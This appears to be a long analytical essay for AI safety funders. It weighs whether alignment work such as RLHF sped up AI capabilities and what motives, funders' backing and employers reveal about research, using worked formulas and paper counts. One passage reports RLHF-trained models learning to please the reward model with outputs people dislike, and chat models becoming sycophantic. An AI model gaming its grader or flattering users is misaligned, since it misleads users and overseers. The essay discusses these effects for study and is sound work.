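Finally, Christiano argued that holding back RLHF would have created an "overhang", a store of unused potential that developers could later exploit all at once. People would have underestimated language models for longer, and progress would have been slower at first but more abrupt once they realised their mistake. He also expected most of the effective safety work to happen when systems were close to being dangerous, so he valued time at that stage more than time in 2020.

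Conjecture replies that there is no clear distinction between using up an overhang and discovering new capabilities, since both give developers more powerful systems sooner. Ngo adds that people in AI safety have used the overhang argument to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public understanding, each time assuming that something else would limit progress later, an assumption that fails if they speed up everything. The supply of computer chips was the most plausible remaining limit, but the AI boom has since drawn enormous sums into hardware. Many safety researchers now also take seriously the idea that AI could improve itself very rapidly through better software alone.

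The comments on *What just happened?* contain a more careful version of the argument. In this version, early progress brings dangerous AI sooner, but society spends longer in the dangerous stage, because less computing power is available at the earlier date and progress at each level of ability is therefore slower. This is coherent, but it only works if early progress does not attract much more money and computing power, and ChatGPT attracted a great deal of both. The overhang arguments are the weakest part of the defence, and even Marks, who thinks most of Christiano's reasons have held up well, calls them bad or half-baked in retrospect.

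### A worked example

Suppose a safety team finds a training method 12 months before anyone else would have, and the method makes capabilities progress 5% faster. After those 12 months, AI is 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 months ahead of where it would have been. The lead then stops growing, because others would have found the method by then anyway.

If dangerous AI arrives 0.6 months sooner, safety researchers lose 0.6 months of preparation. But they also get the method a year early. If it makes the whole safety field 20% more productive during that year, they gain 12 × 0.2 = 2.4 months of work, for a net gain of 1.8 months.

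In general,

net benefit = T × (b − s × v)

where T is the head start in months, b is the boost to safety research, s is the boost to capabilities, and v is the value of a lost month, measured in months of safety work at today's rate. The example assumed that v is 1. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Safety work gained (months) | Safety work lost (months) | Net |
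|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 0.6 | +1.8 |
| Others find the method after 3 months, not 12 | 0.6 | 0.15 | +0.45 |
| Safety research speeds up by 3%, not 20% | 0.36 | 0.6 | −0.24 |
| A lost month is worth ten of today's months | 2.4 | 6 | −3.6 |

The head start multiplies a project's benefit and harm equally, so it changes the size of the net effect but not whether that effect is good or bad. If others would have done the work soon, that is a reason to think the project matters less, but not a reason to think it is good. Whether it is good depends on how much the method helps safety compared with capabilities, and on the value of the lost time.

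That value depends on why the safety field grows. If it grows steadily with time, an earlier deadline removes time from the end, when the field may be ten times larger. The method would then have to boost safety research by more than 50% to be worthwhile. If the field grows because stronger models give researchers more to study, as Christiano believes, faster progress also makes the field grow sooner. The lost time is then mostly time with weak models, and a boost of just over 5% is enough. Christiano estimates RLHF's effect on capabilities at a few tenths of a percent. If he is right, RLHF would need to have helped safety research only slightly to be worthwhile. Even if lost time were worth ten times as much, a boost of a few percent would be enough.

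If some of the harm is permanent, the length of the head start can affect whether the net effect is good or bad. Habryka worried that ChatGPT had drawn more companies into the race and made regulation harder. A product launch with those effects may do almost as much harm one month early as 12 months early, but a shorter head start benefits safety research less.

Conjecture argues that small early gains have large effects later because progress compounds. On a steady exponential curve, an early gain adds more to capability as time passes, but it brings forward the date of each later level by the same amount. If some measure of capability doubles every year, a one-off gain of 5% means every later level arrives about 26 days sooner, whether that level is two years away or ten. The effect on the date grows only if the early gain also speeds up later progress, for example by attracting investors.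 A funder should therefore worry more about a result that could start a boom than about one that improves models slightly.

### Success, society and profit

Steiner thinks alignment research that works will inevitably have some dual use, because a good method of giving an AI its goals will have commercial uses. Steiner finds this partly reassuring, because a method good enough to make dangerous AI possible is probably also good enough to help build safe AI. The remaining danger is that the method makes larger models more profitable before anyone knows how to make them safe.

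Steiner thinks research on one component of an alignment plan is different because others can use the component and ignore the plan. A team may develop a technique for making models robust so that an AI's good goals hold up in unfamiliar situations, and a company may use the same technique to sell its model in new markets. Steiner worries less about making existing products 5% better than about unlocking entirely new abilities. A funder who agrees would consider what abilities a component might make possible, as well as its effect on today's benchmarks.

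Andrew Critch, another safety researcher, goes further and argues that no technical advance is safe in itself. An obedient AI can help its user build an unsafe one, as can a truthful AI by answering the user's questions. Whether such advances help humanity depends on who receives them and how they use them. Critch was happy that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, because it helped the public come to terms with advances in AI, so he does not assume that faster is always worse.

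This shifts the funder's attention from the technique to its likely users. A tool for detecting deception in AI might do more good if used by a government testing institute than by a company that wants permission to launch. But Critch offers no procedure for predicting this beyond thinking carefully about the people involved, and once researchers publish a method, it is available to everyone.

Some alignment researchers see commercial value as an advantage. In 2025 a group who had been talking to US lawmakers argued that companies adopted RLHF because they needed it to compete, whether or not they cared about alignment. They argued that a safety method that improves products will spread by itself, without the goodwill or regulation needed to spread one that makes products worse. They compared this with solar power, which people with no interest in the environment now buy because its cost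 has fallen from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30.

This argument is strong on adoption but weaker on safety, because solar panels replace coal, whereas RLHF increases demand for the technology that worries safety researchers. The group also listed ten papers in which alignment-inspired methods improved performance, but some, such as one on mathematical reasoning, are hard to distinguish from ordinary capabilities research. The group thinks such methods are very unlikely to be enough for superintelligent systems.

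Companies have good reason to pay for profitable methods themselves, so the Cooperative AI Foundation, a philanthropic funder, is wary of commercially valuable research. This concern applies less to a method that will be profitable once it works but is too uncertain for companies to develop. Christiano thought this was true of RLHF in 2017.

### Judging the outcome in 2026

Ngo concludes that work done in the name of alignment played a major part in advancing capabilities, but is not confident that this acceleration was bad for the world. Ngo mainly objects to the argument that somebody worse would have done the same work anyway, which is easy to imagine and very hard to check. Ngo would like people to treat such arguments as rationalisations unless the person making them has shown a lot of integrity. A commenter replied that reasoning about counterfactuals is hard but that there is no great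 alternative. The commenter is right about funders, since every decision to pay for a project assumes that it will make a difference.

Marks asked for a more careful account of the benefits. Today's AI systems could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't. They reason in ordinary language that people can monitor, and they are useful for tasks whose results nobody can check automatically. Marks thinks these advantages probably come in large part from companies building AI from language models. If so, they support the decision to work on language models more than they support RLHF. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected but attributes most of them to luck.

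Another commenter argued that companies will eventually fix the alignment problems that customers and politicians can see, so solving them early gains little and safety researchers would do better to work on problems that are harder to notice. The reply was that a fault can be obvious enough for a company to want to fix it but not obvious enough for governments to halt AI development until it is fixed. Safety work on visible problems may then still matter, because development will continue in the meantime.

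There is also evidence that training on graded outputs can teach a model to please the grader. Christiano acknowledged in 2023 that RLHF produces models that avoid what looks bad, although some bad things look fine. His former team at OpenAI had already measured a form of this when it trained models to summarise text. Moderate training against the reward model improved the summaries, but too much led the model to produce summaries that the reward model scored highly but people disliked. The InstructGPT result may be a milder case. Beth Barnes, another safety researcher, told Ngo that the model probably did so well partly because OpenAI had trained it on its raters' preferences. The finding that more capable chat models are more sycophantic fits this pattern, though it does not isolate the effect of RLHF.

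Critics can cite this as a flaw in a method that companies now use widely. Christiano defended RLHF by arguing that it makes such failures easier to study, and the summarising experiment did that while the models were still weak. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic alignment researchers, praised the team for anticipating the problem and measuring it. When a commenter pointed this out, Ngo moved slightly towards the view that RLHF had been a reasonable bet at the time.

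Irving has since left the AI companies, first for the UK AI Security Institute and then to lead Resolution. On joining the institute, he wrote that technical safety work inside AI companies both improves safety and speeds up AI. He still thought the arguments for doing it were correct in many cases, but had found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

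## What researchers' intentions reveal

Christiano and Irving wanted RLHF to make AI safer, but critics blame it for helping to start a race to build more powerful AI. Researchers' intentions might still be useful to a funder in three ways. They could determine which research counts as alignment research, help predict a project's effects, and guide the many decisions researchers make once they have the money and the funder is no longer watching. These claims need different evidence, and a funder can accept one and reject the others.

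### Defining the field by its goals

In the comments on *Defining alignment research*, a reader proposed a simpler definition than Ngo's table of worst cases and inner workings. Research would count as alignment research if it primarily aimed to make AI aligned, and as capabilities research if it primarily aimed to make AI more capable. The commenter thought motives were easier to judge than effects because people usually state their motives. Researchers also know their own motives much better than the long-term impact of their work.

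Ngo replied with two cases that the definition handles awkwardly. Many interpretability researchers simply want to know how neural networks work, so the definition excludes their work even if the results help alignment. It includes the work of someone who designs a training run for a leading model so that safety researchers can study it, even though that person is building a more powerful model. Ngo would bet that part of Anthropic's scaling team thinks this way.

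The commenter accepted that the curious scientist is doing basic science, which is neither alignment nor capabilities research. The training run is a harder case. One answer is to look only at the project's immediate aim, which is to make the model more capable, whatever its designers hope to do with it afterwards. That excludes the run from alignment research, but it also means that the researcher's deeper reasons no longer determine how the work is classified.

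Ngo's test case was Chris Olah, who led Anthropic's early interpretability research and who, in Ngo's view, has done more than almost anyone to benefit alignment. Ngo is confident that Olah cares about alignment, but cannot tell whether curiosity makes up 10% or 90% of his motivation, and doubts that anyone could measure it. If motive determines whether research counts as alignment, someone could read all of Olah's interpretability papers and still not know whether they qualified. If the author were unknown, the reader would have to search social media to find out how close that person was to the AI safety community.

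This objection is strong for someone sorting published papers but weaker for a funder, who talks to applicants and their former colleagues anyway. Funders do have to take seriously Ngo's other worry, that grants would go to people who express the right beliefs and that a field which admits people on that basis will split into factions.

The commenter who wanted to define the field by its goals meant the definition as advice to researchers choosing what to work on. The commenter agreed that grantmakers should judge whether a proposal seems useful for alignment, rather than what the researcher intends.

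Commenters in the thread then disagreed about whether curiosity or concern leads to better research. Ngo would rather an interpretability team hire someone who is fascinated by neural networks but gives little thought to alignment than someone who cares deeply about AI but finds networks dull. He cited Darwin and Newton as evidence that intrinsic interest produces the most important breakthroughs. Another commenter would hire the person who cares, and cited Sam Marks's efforts to make interpretability techniques useful, while noting that Marks built on work by people who did not have that goal. Both sides chose their examples from successes, so a case like Darwin's is weak evidence of how often curious people produce something that matters for a particular problem.

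Oliver Habryka said that Olah's work was close to irrelevant to alignment and that motivation basically explained why. When asked whether he had inferred the irrelevance from the motive, he said he had instead judged the work against his own detailed view of the alignment problem. It is sensible for a funder, too, to judge a project before considering the researcher's motive, because the motive can help explain that judgment but doesn't replace it.

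### A fund manager's case for optimism

The claim that intention predicts effects came up when Linch (2023), a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, appealed for donations. A reader replied that they would have sent $300,000 to $400,000 that day, but worried that AI safety was a front for funding capabilities. Linch would not promise that a donation would do more good than harm, and said the most obvious way for it to go wrong was by advancing capabilities more than safety.

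Another manager of the fund, who worked at ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, was more reassuring. This manager had looked at past capabilities advances by people working in the name of AI safety and found that the overwhelming majority came from people who were directly trying to improve capabilities. GPT-3, for example, was not a side effect of alignment research. The only exception the manager could think of was the applied work on RLHF. If this is right, a project that really aims at safety will probably advance capabilities only modestly.

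The manager also argued that, leaving aside foundational work, research aimed at a goal is "probably 10x more effective" at advancing it than research that is only incidentally related. The 10x figure is the manager's rough guess.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 people work on safety and 2,000 on capabilities, and each adds ten units of progress to their own field and one to the other, a multiplier of ten. Safety then gains 1,000 units from its own researchers and 2,000 from capabilities researchers, for a total of 3,000, while capabilities gain 20,100. One more safety researcher speeds up safety by about 0.33% and capabilities by about 0.005%. With a multiplier of two, the figures are about 0.09% and 0.02%, which still favours safety, so the argument holds even if the multiplier is well below ten.

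The calculation assumes that projects are roughly average. A single safety researcher whose side effect was 1,000 units instead of one would speed up capabilities by 5%, far more than the gain to safety. Habryka thinks roughly this happened with RLHF. Steiner points out that safety researchers pick topics they expect to matter for powerful AI, which suggests that their side effects are larger than those of a randomly chosen researcher. The numbers also imply that two-thirds of safety progress comes from capabilities researchers by accident, which many people in the field would find hard to believe. The calculation is useful for assessing a funder's whole portfolio, but not for identifying a single grant that could do serious damage.

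### Founders with safety motives

The same history looks much worse when judged by what safety-minded people chose to do. Linch thought the community around AI safety was very likely responsible for some of the decade's worst capabilities externalities, referring mostly to the founding of companies. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg were concerned about safety when they founded DeepMind. Yudkowsky introduced them to Peter Thiel, their first funder.

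According to *What just happened?*, Legg had given talks warning about the risks of very powerful AI before he co-founded the company. He later started two teams there, one to work on the safety of such systems and another, which some colleagues called the "danger team", to build them.

Dario Amodei led OpenAI's push from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and GPT-3, which he justified partly by arguing that it would help alignment research. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a language model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. He later co-founded Anthropic, whose first paper presented building a general language assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly.

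The fund manager believes cases like GPT-3 show that safety research rarely backfires, because the advances came from capabilities projects. Ngo concludes from them that people who talked about safety built much of the industry that now worries them. Both can be right, because the record is fairly good evidence that a project's immediate aim predicts its effects, but poor evidence that someone who worries about AI will choose a safe aim. Funders should therefore pay more attention to what an applicant proposes to build or find out than to why the applicant says it matters.

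The manager's count also depends on who labels the projects. If WebGPT and Anthropic's assistant count as safety research, which is how their researchers presented them, they are two more exceptions, both large. The count holds only if the labeller looks at what the researchers made and ignores what they called it.

Some people think the founders' motives have helped in other ways. A commenter on *What just happened?* argued that other companies and universities would have built powerful AI anyway, though more slowly, and that it is better to have builders who care about the risk. If no company head had spoken about extinction, people who warned politicians about it would look like complete outsiders. This is a reasonable defence of having such people in charge, but only if they still act on their concerns when doing so becomes expensive. The 2026 post *did the alignment community underestimate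 its power* lists mistakes that people in AI safety seem likely to repeat, including trusting Anthropic too much, as the field once trusted OpenAI.

Money also affects what researchers with a given motive aim to do. The fund manager knew of people who were interviewing for Anthropic's capabilities teams because they wanted a job close to safety with some job security, and that was what they could find. The manager guessed that a shortage of grants was sending more researchers to Anthropic. These people may have had the same motives as the fund's grantees but differed in who had offered to pay them.

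### What a stated motive is worth

Suppose a funder receives 200 applications, and half of the projects would favour safety. Of those 100 applicants, 90 state a safety motive. Of the other 100, 60 do. The funder now reads an application that states one. It is one of 150, of which 90 favour safety, so the chance that this project does has risen from 50% to 60%. In general,

chance = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

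where p is the chance before reading the statement, a is the share of favourable projects whose applicants state the motive, and b is the share of the others. If the funder had started at 20%, the statement would raise the chance only to 27%.

All 60 may be honest, but some who want to make AI safe will be wrong about what their project will do.

A safety fund will usually learn even less, because every applicant knows what the money is for. Stating the motive takes no effort, and the fund practically asks for it in its call for proposals. Once all 200 applicants state it, a and b are both 100% and the chance stays at 50%, even if nobody's motives have changed.

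The table compares this with a fact that is harder to arrange. All the percentages are invented, and each row starts from 50%.

| What the funder learns | Share of favourable projects | Share of the others | Chance the project favours safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a safety motive | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| States no safety motive | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| States the motive, as everyone does | 100% | 100% | 50% |
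| Has turned down a capabilities job | 30% | 5% | 86% |
| Has not turned one down | 70% | 95% | 42% |

In this example, silence about safety is more informative than a statement about it. But treating silence as evidence would count against someone like Olah if he wrote only about his curiosity, and it stops working as soon as applicants notice. Silence can also have other causes, such as pressure from an employer. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, who started in 2018, recalls that the company guided researchers to answer questions about extinction risk by calling it alarmism from science fiction. A researcher there who was worried about the risk might never have said so publicly.

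Turning down a job is strong evidence that an applicant favours safety, but not having done so is much weaker evidence against it, since most good applicants haven't turned one down either. If turning down the job and stating the motive are independent within each group, an applicant who has done both has a 90% chance of favouring safety.

### Decisions after the grant

Even a funder who learns little about a project from the researchers' motives may care about them because they could affect decisions the proposal didn't anticipate. Suppose a team gets three years of funding for interpretability. In the second year, it discovers that its tool can pick out the most useful training examples, which would make training much cheaper. The team has to decide whether to publish, whom to tell first, and whether to spend the last year on hidden flaws in models or on the new discovery. The funder will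 probably hear about these decisions after the team has made them.

Concern about AI seems to have affected decisions like these in cases besides the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's secrecy. According to Ngo, a researcher known as Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting more than a year before it became mainstream, but did not publicise it widely for fear of speeding up capabilities. Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, says that at a retreat in early 2023 his colleagues discussed giving language models a scratchpad to think in, and the software that would make them better agents. They wrote none of it up and went back to the theory of agents made up of other agents.

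These accounts come mostly from the researchers or their friends, and other teams soon found the same ideas. They still show why motive matters more for some grants than for others. A team that has agreed to build a particular benchmark and keep half of its questions private has few decisions left that its motives could affect, while a five-year fellowship or a new institute leaves most of those decisions open.

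### Evidence that is harder to fake

Kulveit complained that his group got almost no credit for choosing not to publish on the untapped abilities of language models. The group had trouble keeping people and raising money, and it might have become larger and more famous if it had published. Such restraint is hard to credit because anyone can claim to have had a brilliant idea and kept quiet about it.

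One reader suggested publishing a hash of each withheld idea, a short code that can later prove a document existed without revealing its contents. Another had considered this and decided against it, because showing that the idea was good would take a lot of writing and perhaps experiments. A third thought that having an idea was only a small part of making an advance. A funder can avoid some of these problems by asking to see the unpublished notes in confidence.

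Outsiders can also be wrong about who held back. Ngo had claimed that Amodei, unlike Janus, was unwilling to withhold even the paper on scaling laws, but he retracted the claim after seeing further evidence. Companies also keep results secret for commercial reasons. Marks says he now publishes less of his work at Anthropic because some of it is routine, some reveals how the company trains its models, and some makes the models more valuable, so he would have to argue with colleagues who care more about winning the commercial race. He tests his own motives in nearly the opposite way to Janus's restraint, by asking whether he would be glad for every AI developer to have a result. If he would, he probably did not produce it to put Anthropic ahead. A withheld result is therefore good evidence of concern about capabilities only if the researcher gave something up by withholding it.

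Refused job offers are easier to check than intentions. The fund manager who defended safety research said they had turned down a job at Anthropic the previous December. Ngo left DeepMind in 2020 to do conceptual research at Cambridge, with less money and prestige than later. Ngo thinks this move deserves more credit than leaving OpenAI, which happened mainly because a team there had closed. But this evidence favours people companies wanted to hire. As one commenter pointed out, it is usually impossible to tell people who chose not to join a lab from those who could not have got in.

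A funder that looks for dramatic resignations will also overlook people who saw the problem early and stayed away from AI labs. Daniel Kokotajlo became well known for leaving OpenAI and warning the public about what he had seen. Kulveit argues that a more far-sighted Kokotajlo would never have joined, and hardly anyone would have heard of him.

Ngo also warns against treating generosity as a sign that someone can be trusted with power. People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time, have treated donations and veganism this way. But Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's biggest donors, committed fraud, which showed that altruism and integrity are different. Ngo thinks someone's criticism of powerful people is much better evidence when few others around them are criticising those people. For a grant applicant, those powerful people might include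 the funder.

Ngo would also like people to state publicly the beliefs their decisions depend on, and to say so if those beliefs prove false or they change their minds. Ngo argues that if Amodei had publicly discussed an intention for Anthropic not to advance capabilities, its employees and the wider field could have responded properly when the company began to advance the frontier.

A grant applicant could make a specific commitment in a few sentences. A team might write that it will stop if its method raises a model's score on a general reasoning test by more than three points, or that it will not release code until someone outside the team has checked for such gains. Such a commitment is easy to write, so at the time of the application it is hardly better evidence than a stated motive. It becomes useful later, because the funder can check whether the team kept to it, while a promise only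 to be careful is too vague to check.

### Motives that drift

An applicant's motive can be sincere and still not last. Ngo admits joining OpenAI in large part for money, prestige and closeness to power. Years later, Ngo came across an early post that questioned the field's silence about AI companies. Ngo had strongly downvoted it, probably out of fear that it would alienate OpenAI.

Ngo also recalls Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress would help safety by using up an overhang of computing power. When Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add computing power, he concluded that Altman had lied about his motives. Altman could also have changed his mind, or had other reasons for wanting the factories. Either way, people who had trusted the company because of the argument no longer had that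 reason to trust it.

Kulveit thinks such shifts are normal. He argues that people's beliefs move until the well-paid option seems harmless or even helpful, and that few people decide to endanger the world for money. Intelligence doesn't protect them, in his view, because clever people produce better justifications. A commenter who could probably earn ten times as much in capabilities work objected to his tone, arguing that anyone who keeps in mind that the work might kill them and everyone they love will find the offer easy to refuse. Kulveit replied that he knew perhaps tens of people who could reliably reason like that, and that most people can't sustain repeated sacrifice.

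The pressure is mostly towards capabilities, because that is where the salaries are and investors expect a return. It is hard to name a company that set out to build more capable AI and gradually became an alignment organisation. Individuals sometimes move in the other direction, as Christiano and Irving did when they left AI companies for government work, though Ngo gives them only limited credit because government offers another kind of power. These recollections concern a few prominent people, mostly at three companies, so they cannot show how often an ordinary grantee's motives change.

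Researchers' intentions give a funder a reason to look at a team's work again when the team asks to renew its grant. By then, the team may have had to choose between a safety question and a more profitable one, and the funder can find out which it chose.

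## What a funder's backing or an employer reveals

Outsiders seldom know why researchers chose a project, but they can usually find out who paid for it and who employs the researchers. If a safety funder paid for it, someone probably read a proposal and approved of it. If a company's safety team did the work, the company at least calls it safety research. It is easy to read too much into either fact, because a funder may want something from a grant besides the research, and a company has commercial reasons for much of what its safety staff do.

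### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) explained why it had recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, at $10 million a year for three years. The grant was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it on any of its work. As part of the deal, the foundation's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and began overseeing its safety and governance work with one other board member. According to the blogger Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the grant was larger than all the foundation's other AI safety grants combined.

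In its published reasons for the OpenAI grant, the foundation said it expected general support to do some good by itself, but that the case for the grant "hinges on" the partnership with OpenAI. It also noted that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art in AI. OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research, and the foundation proposed the larger arrangement. Someone who saw only the list of grants might have concluded that the foundation thought OpenAI was doing the best safety research in the world.

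The foundation wanted to be closely involved with one of the few industry groups that were openly trying to build transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake society), had top researchers and were advancing the field. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. If such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on the outcome than organisations working only on reducing risk. The foundation also doubted that anyone could plan ten years ahead, so it preferred a relationship that would let it react to events rather than committing to one line of research. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research and the study of future policy problems.

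This reasoning could justify a grant to an organisation whose research the funder thinks is harmful, provided the funder's influence reduces the harm enough. The foundation's plan for reviewing the grant allowed for something like this, since after three years the foundation would ask whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant positive force, or whether the foundation's involvement was helping OpenAI become one.

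The foundation also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The foundation had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind largely on its technical advisers' views, so its high opinion of OpenAI depended partly on people who worked there. Those views proved right about OpenAI's importance, and people inside an organisation know things about it that outsiders don't.

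### What the grant bought

About a year later OpenAI still listed Karnofsky on its board. In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had reread messages from the time and talked to him said Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. The commenter added that any board member's effect is difficult to establish. The foundation had therefore based its largest AI safety grant on a benefit that outsiders could hardly check, even years afterwards.

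People in the discussion also disagreed about whether the grant had sped up OpenAI's research. The same commenter thought there was practically no chance that OpenAI would have failed to get started without it. The commenter thought it more likely that OpenAI would have raised money sooner than it did in 2019, or that its other donors would have given more.

Another commenter compared research like OpenAI's to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has perhaps a 1% chance of producing a spectacular model. A lab with only $30 million has a 26% chance of at least one success. Another $30 million raises the chance from 63% to 73% for a lab that already has $100 million, and adds almost nothing for a lab with $1 billion. OpenAI's first donors had promised up to $1 billion, so how much the $30 million helped depends on how much of that pledge OpenAI could have used. Someone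 who had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI lab, thought this was a bad comparison because Vicarious had kept raising money on a good story and small milestones, without needing a spectacular success.

If the money hardly mattered to OpenAI, OpenAI must have wanted something else from the grant. Hoffman argued that it wanted the foundation's endorsement as a safety venture. A commenter recalled that Sam Altman had been inviting the foundation to join in, not trying to sell a board seat, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. On Hoffman's account, the grant was misleading evidence because the foundation wanted to change OpenAI's behaviour but made OpenAI look safer to everyone else before it had changed anything.

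### One judgement under several names

Good Ventures published its own page about the OpenAI grant, giving the same reasons as Open Philanthropy's page. The two pages count as one endorsement, because Open Philanthropy investigated grants and Good Ventures paid for them.

Suppose half of all projects favour safety, and a funder backs 60% of those and 20% of the rest. Its backing raises the chance that a project favours safety from 50% to 75%. If another funder with the same record independently backs the project, the chance rises to 90%. If the second funder always copies the first, the chance stays at 75%. If it copies half the time and decides independently the other half, the chance rises only to 80%, so its backing adds 5 percentage points instead of 15.

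AI safety funders can easily copy one another without meaning to, because grantmakers rely on conversations with their peers and, in a small field, often consult the same experts. If funders share an assumption, such as that RLHF was a reasonable bet, and it is wrong, they will make the same mistake even if they never talk. Coefficient Giving usually needs only an investigator and one approver to make a grant, so its support may reflect the opinion of just two people.

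An endorsement is more informative if the endorser saw something that others could not, such as unpublished results or a frank reference from a former colleague. It is also more informative if the endorser usually disagrees with the project's other supporters. A funder who hears that a project already has backing can ask who looked into it, what they read, and whether they were judging the research or hoping to influence the people doing it. Even short answers would be more useful than three more endorsements. But when funders decide independently, there is a risk that a bad project will go ahead because just one of them approves it.

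### Companies that co-fund, and grantees who join them

AI companies also put their names to safety research that others carry out, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft do in the UK's Alignment Project.

A company that co-funds research could want useful results, a better reputation, or progress on a problem that it would not tackle alone. It is unlikely to be seeking a secret advantage, since its rivals can read whatever the grantees publish. Co-funding is therefore weak evidence of a selfish motive, but it is no evidence that the capabilities externality is small, because a published method can speed up every company at once. In a pool with 16 backers, it may also be unclear which of them wanted a particular project, so knowing that a company backs the programme is little help in judging any one grant.

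People also move between funders' grants and companies. When a researcher takes a safety grant and later joins an AI company, the grant can look like training for the industry. Open Philanthropy partly intended this kind of movement in 2017. One benefit it expected from its partnership with OpenAI was better career options for people who wanted to do safety research.

Refusing grants may send even more people to companies. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund suspected this was happening with Anthropic, but gave no figures. Suppose a fund supports ten people who already work on safety, and three of them later join AI companies. If six would have joined without the grants, the fund has kept three away. But if the fund recruited its ten grantees from fields such as physics, and none would otherwise have considered an AI company, it has given the industry three additional hires. The argument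 therefore supports grants to experienced researchers much more strongly than it supports programmes that bring in newcomers.

The work these people do once they join a company also matters. Some join teams that build stronger models, while others join safety teams, whose published work gives some idea of what companies want from those teams.

### What company safety teams publish

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on safe AI development, which they defined as developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They drew up 11 research topics from existing agendas and conversations with experts, then collected papers from January 2022 to July 2024 that either appeared on a company's website or had a first author who listed one of the companies as an affiliation.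 They found the papers by affiliated authors by searching a preprint server for titles containing safety terms.

They read the title and abstract of each paper, and read further when they were unsure whether it was relevant. This left 80 papers. They put each under the single topic that fitted best and used a language model to check their choices. They corrected their first version because a fault in their code had left out some relevant papers.

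They also asked what commercial reasons a company would have to work on each topic. They considered its reputation, current or likely regulation, and whether the research would make its products more useful.

| Topic | Papers | Main commercial considerations |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback (RLHF and its successors) | 31 | Makes chatbots much more helpful and less offensive |
| Mechanistic interpretability (translating a network's workings into human concepts) | 19 | Attracts technical staff; may help engineers design better models |
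| Robustness | 10 | Opens up high-stakes uses; prevents embarrassing failures |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Satisfies regulators; supports claims of safety |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Restrictions could make AI agents less valuable |
| Honest AI | 3 | Fewer false outputs could open new markets |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's deep learning) | 2 | Unlikely to improve products soon |
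| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Helps with privacy law; little gain in usefulness |
| Model organisms (simple models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | Risks bad publicity, new regulation and legal liability |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Useful as agents spread, but blame for failures is unclear |
| Control of untrusted AI | 0 | Could make misaligned models usable; awkward to advertise |

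The four largest topics account for 69 of the 80 papers, and companies have a clear commercial interest in at least three of them. Delaney and colleagues thought that companies would benefit from work on the largest topic, human feedback, mainly because it makes their products more helpful. They expected companies to prefer feedback methods that bring benefits quickly, such as RLHF, to speculative ones such as debate.

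Interpretability fits the pattern less well, because its commercial benefits are indirect. The study suggests that this research may owe more to Anthropic's history and values than to incentives. Anthropic wrote 12 of the interpretability papers, but the study gives the total as 17 in one passage and 19 in its table.

Honest AI is an exception in the other direction, because it has clear commercial value but only three papers. One possible reason is that companies keep their most profitable findings secret. If so, the published papers understate how much of their safety work is useful to the business. Delaney and colleagues give a different reason for secrecy in robustness research, which is that publishing a defence can help attackers get round it.

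The commercial analysis is more helpful than the counts for interpreting an employer's name on a paper. A company has strong business reasons to teach its chatbot to follow instructions, so its safety team's involvement adds very little evidence that the work is safety research. It has reasons not to build a deceptive model and publish the result, which could alarm customers and be cited in court as proof that it knew of a danger. When a company's researchers build and publish such a model anyway, as Anthropic's have, the safety label is much more believable.

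Delaney and colleagues predicted that three topics would progress slowly without outside money: model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. Funders can use this list as a rough guide to what companies would not do on their own, but the study did not judge how promising each topic was or whether research on it could do harm. The study's count of zero papers on multi-agent safety is partly a result of its search rules, which missed relevant DeepMind work with titles that did not fit the rules or first authors from outside the company. Amodei, by then at Anthropic, and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which suggests that the companies' leaders cared about the topic more than the count implies.

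### Newer counts

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, did a broader study of 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Meta and Microsoft as well as the three above) and six American universities. With the help of a language model, they classed 1,178 as research on safety and reliability, 383 from companies and 795 from universities. Their totals imply that this was about 15% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

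Companies wrote fewer papers, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were each cited far more for safety and reliability work than any of the six universities. Company research also focused increasingly on alignment and on testing models before release, while work on bias had declined.

The results depend partly on what counts as a company paper. Suppose a paper on a preprint server has five authors, and only the first works at OpenAI. Delaney and colleagues would count it as a company paper if it was on a relevant topic. Strauss and colleagues divided most papers among institutions by authorship, so they would credit OpenAI with a fifth of it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put an asterisk beside "industry-affiliated" references, which they define as papers that an AI company published or that have more than half their authors at one, so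 the five-author paper would not get an asterisk. The asterisk is a sensible way to use an employer's name, since readers learn of a possible interest and can still draw their own conclusions.

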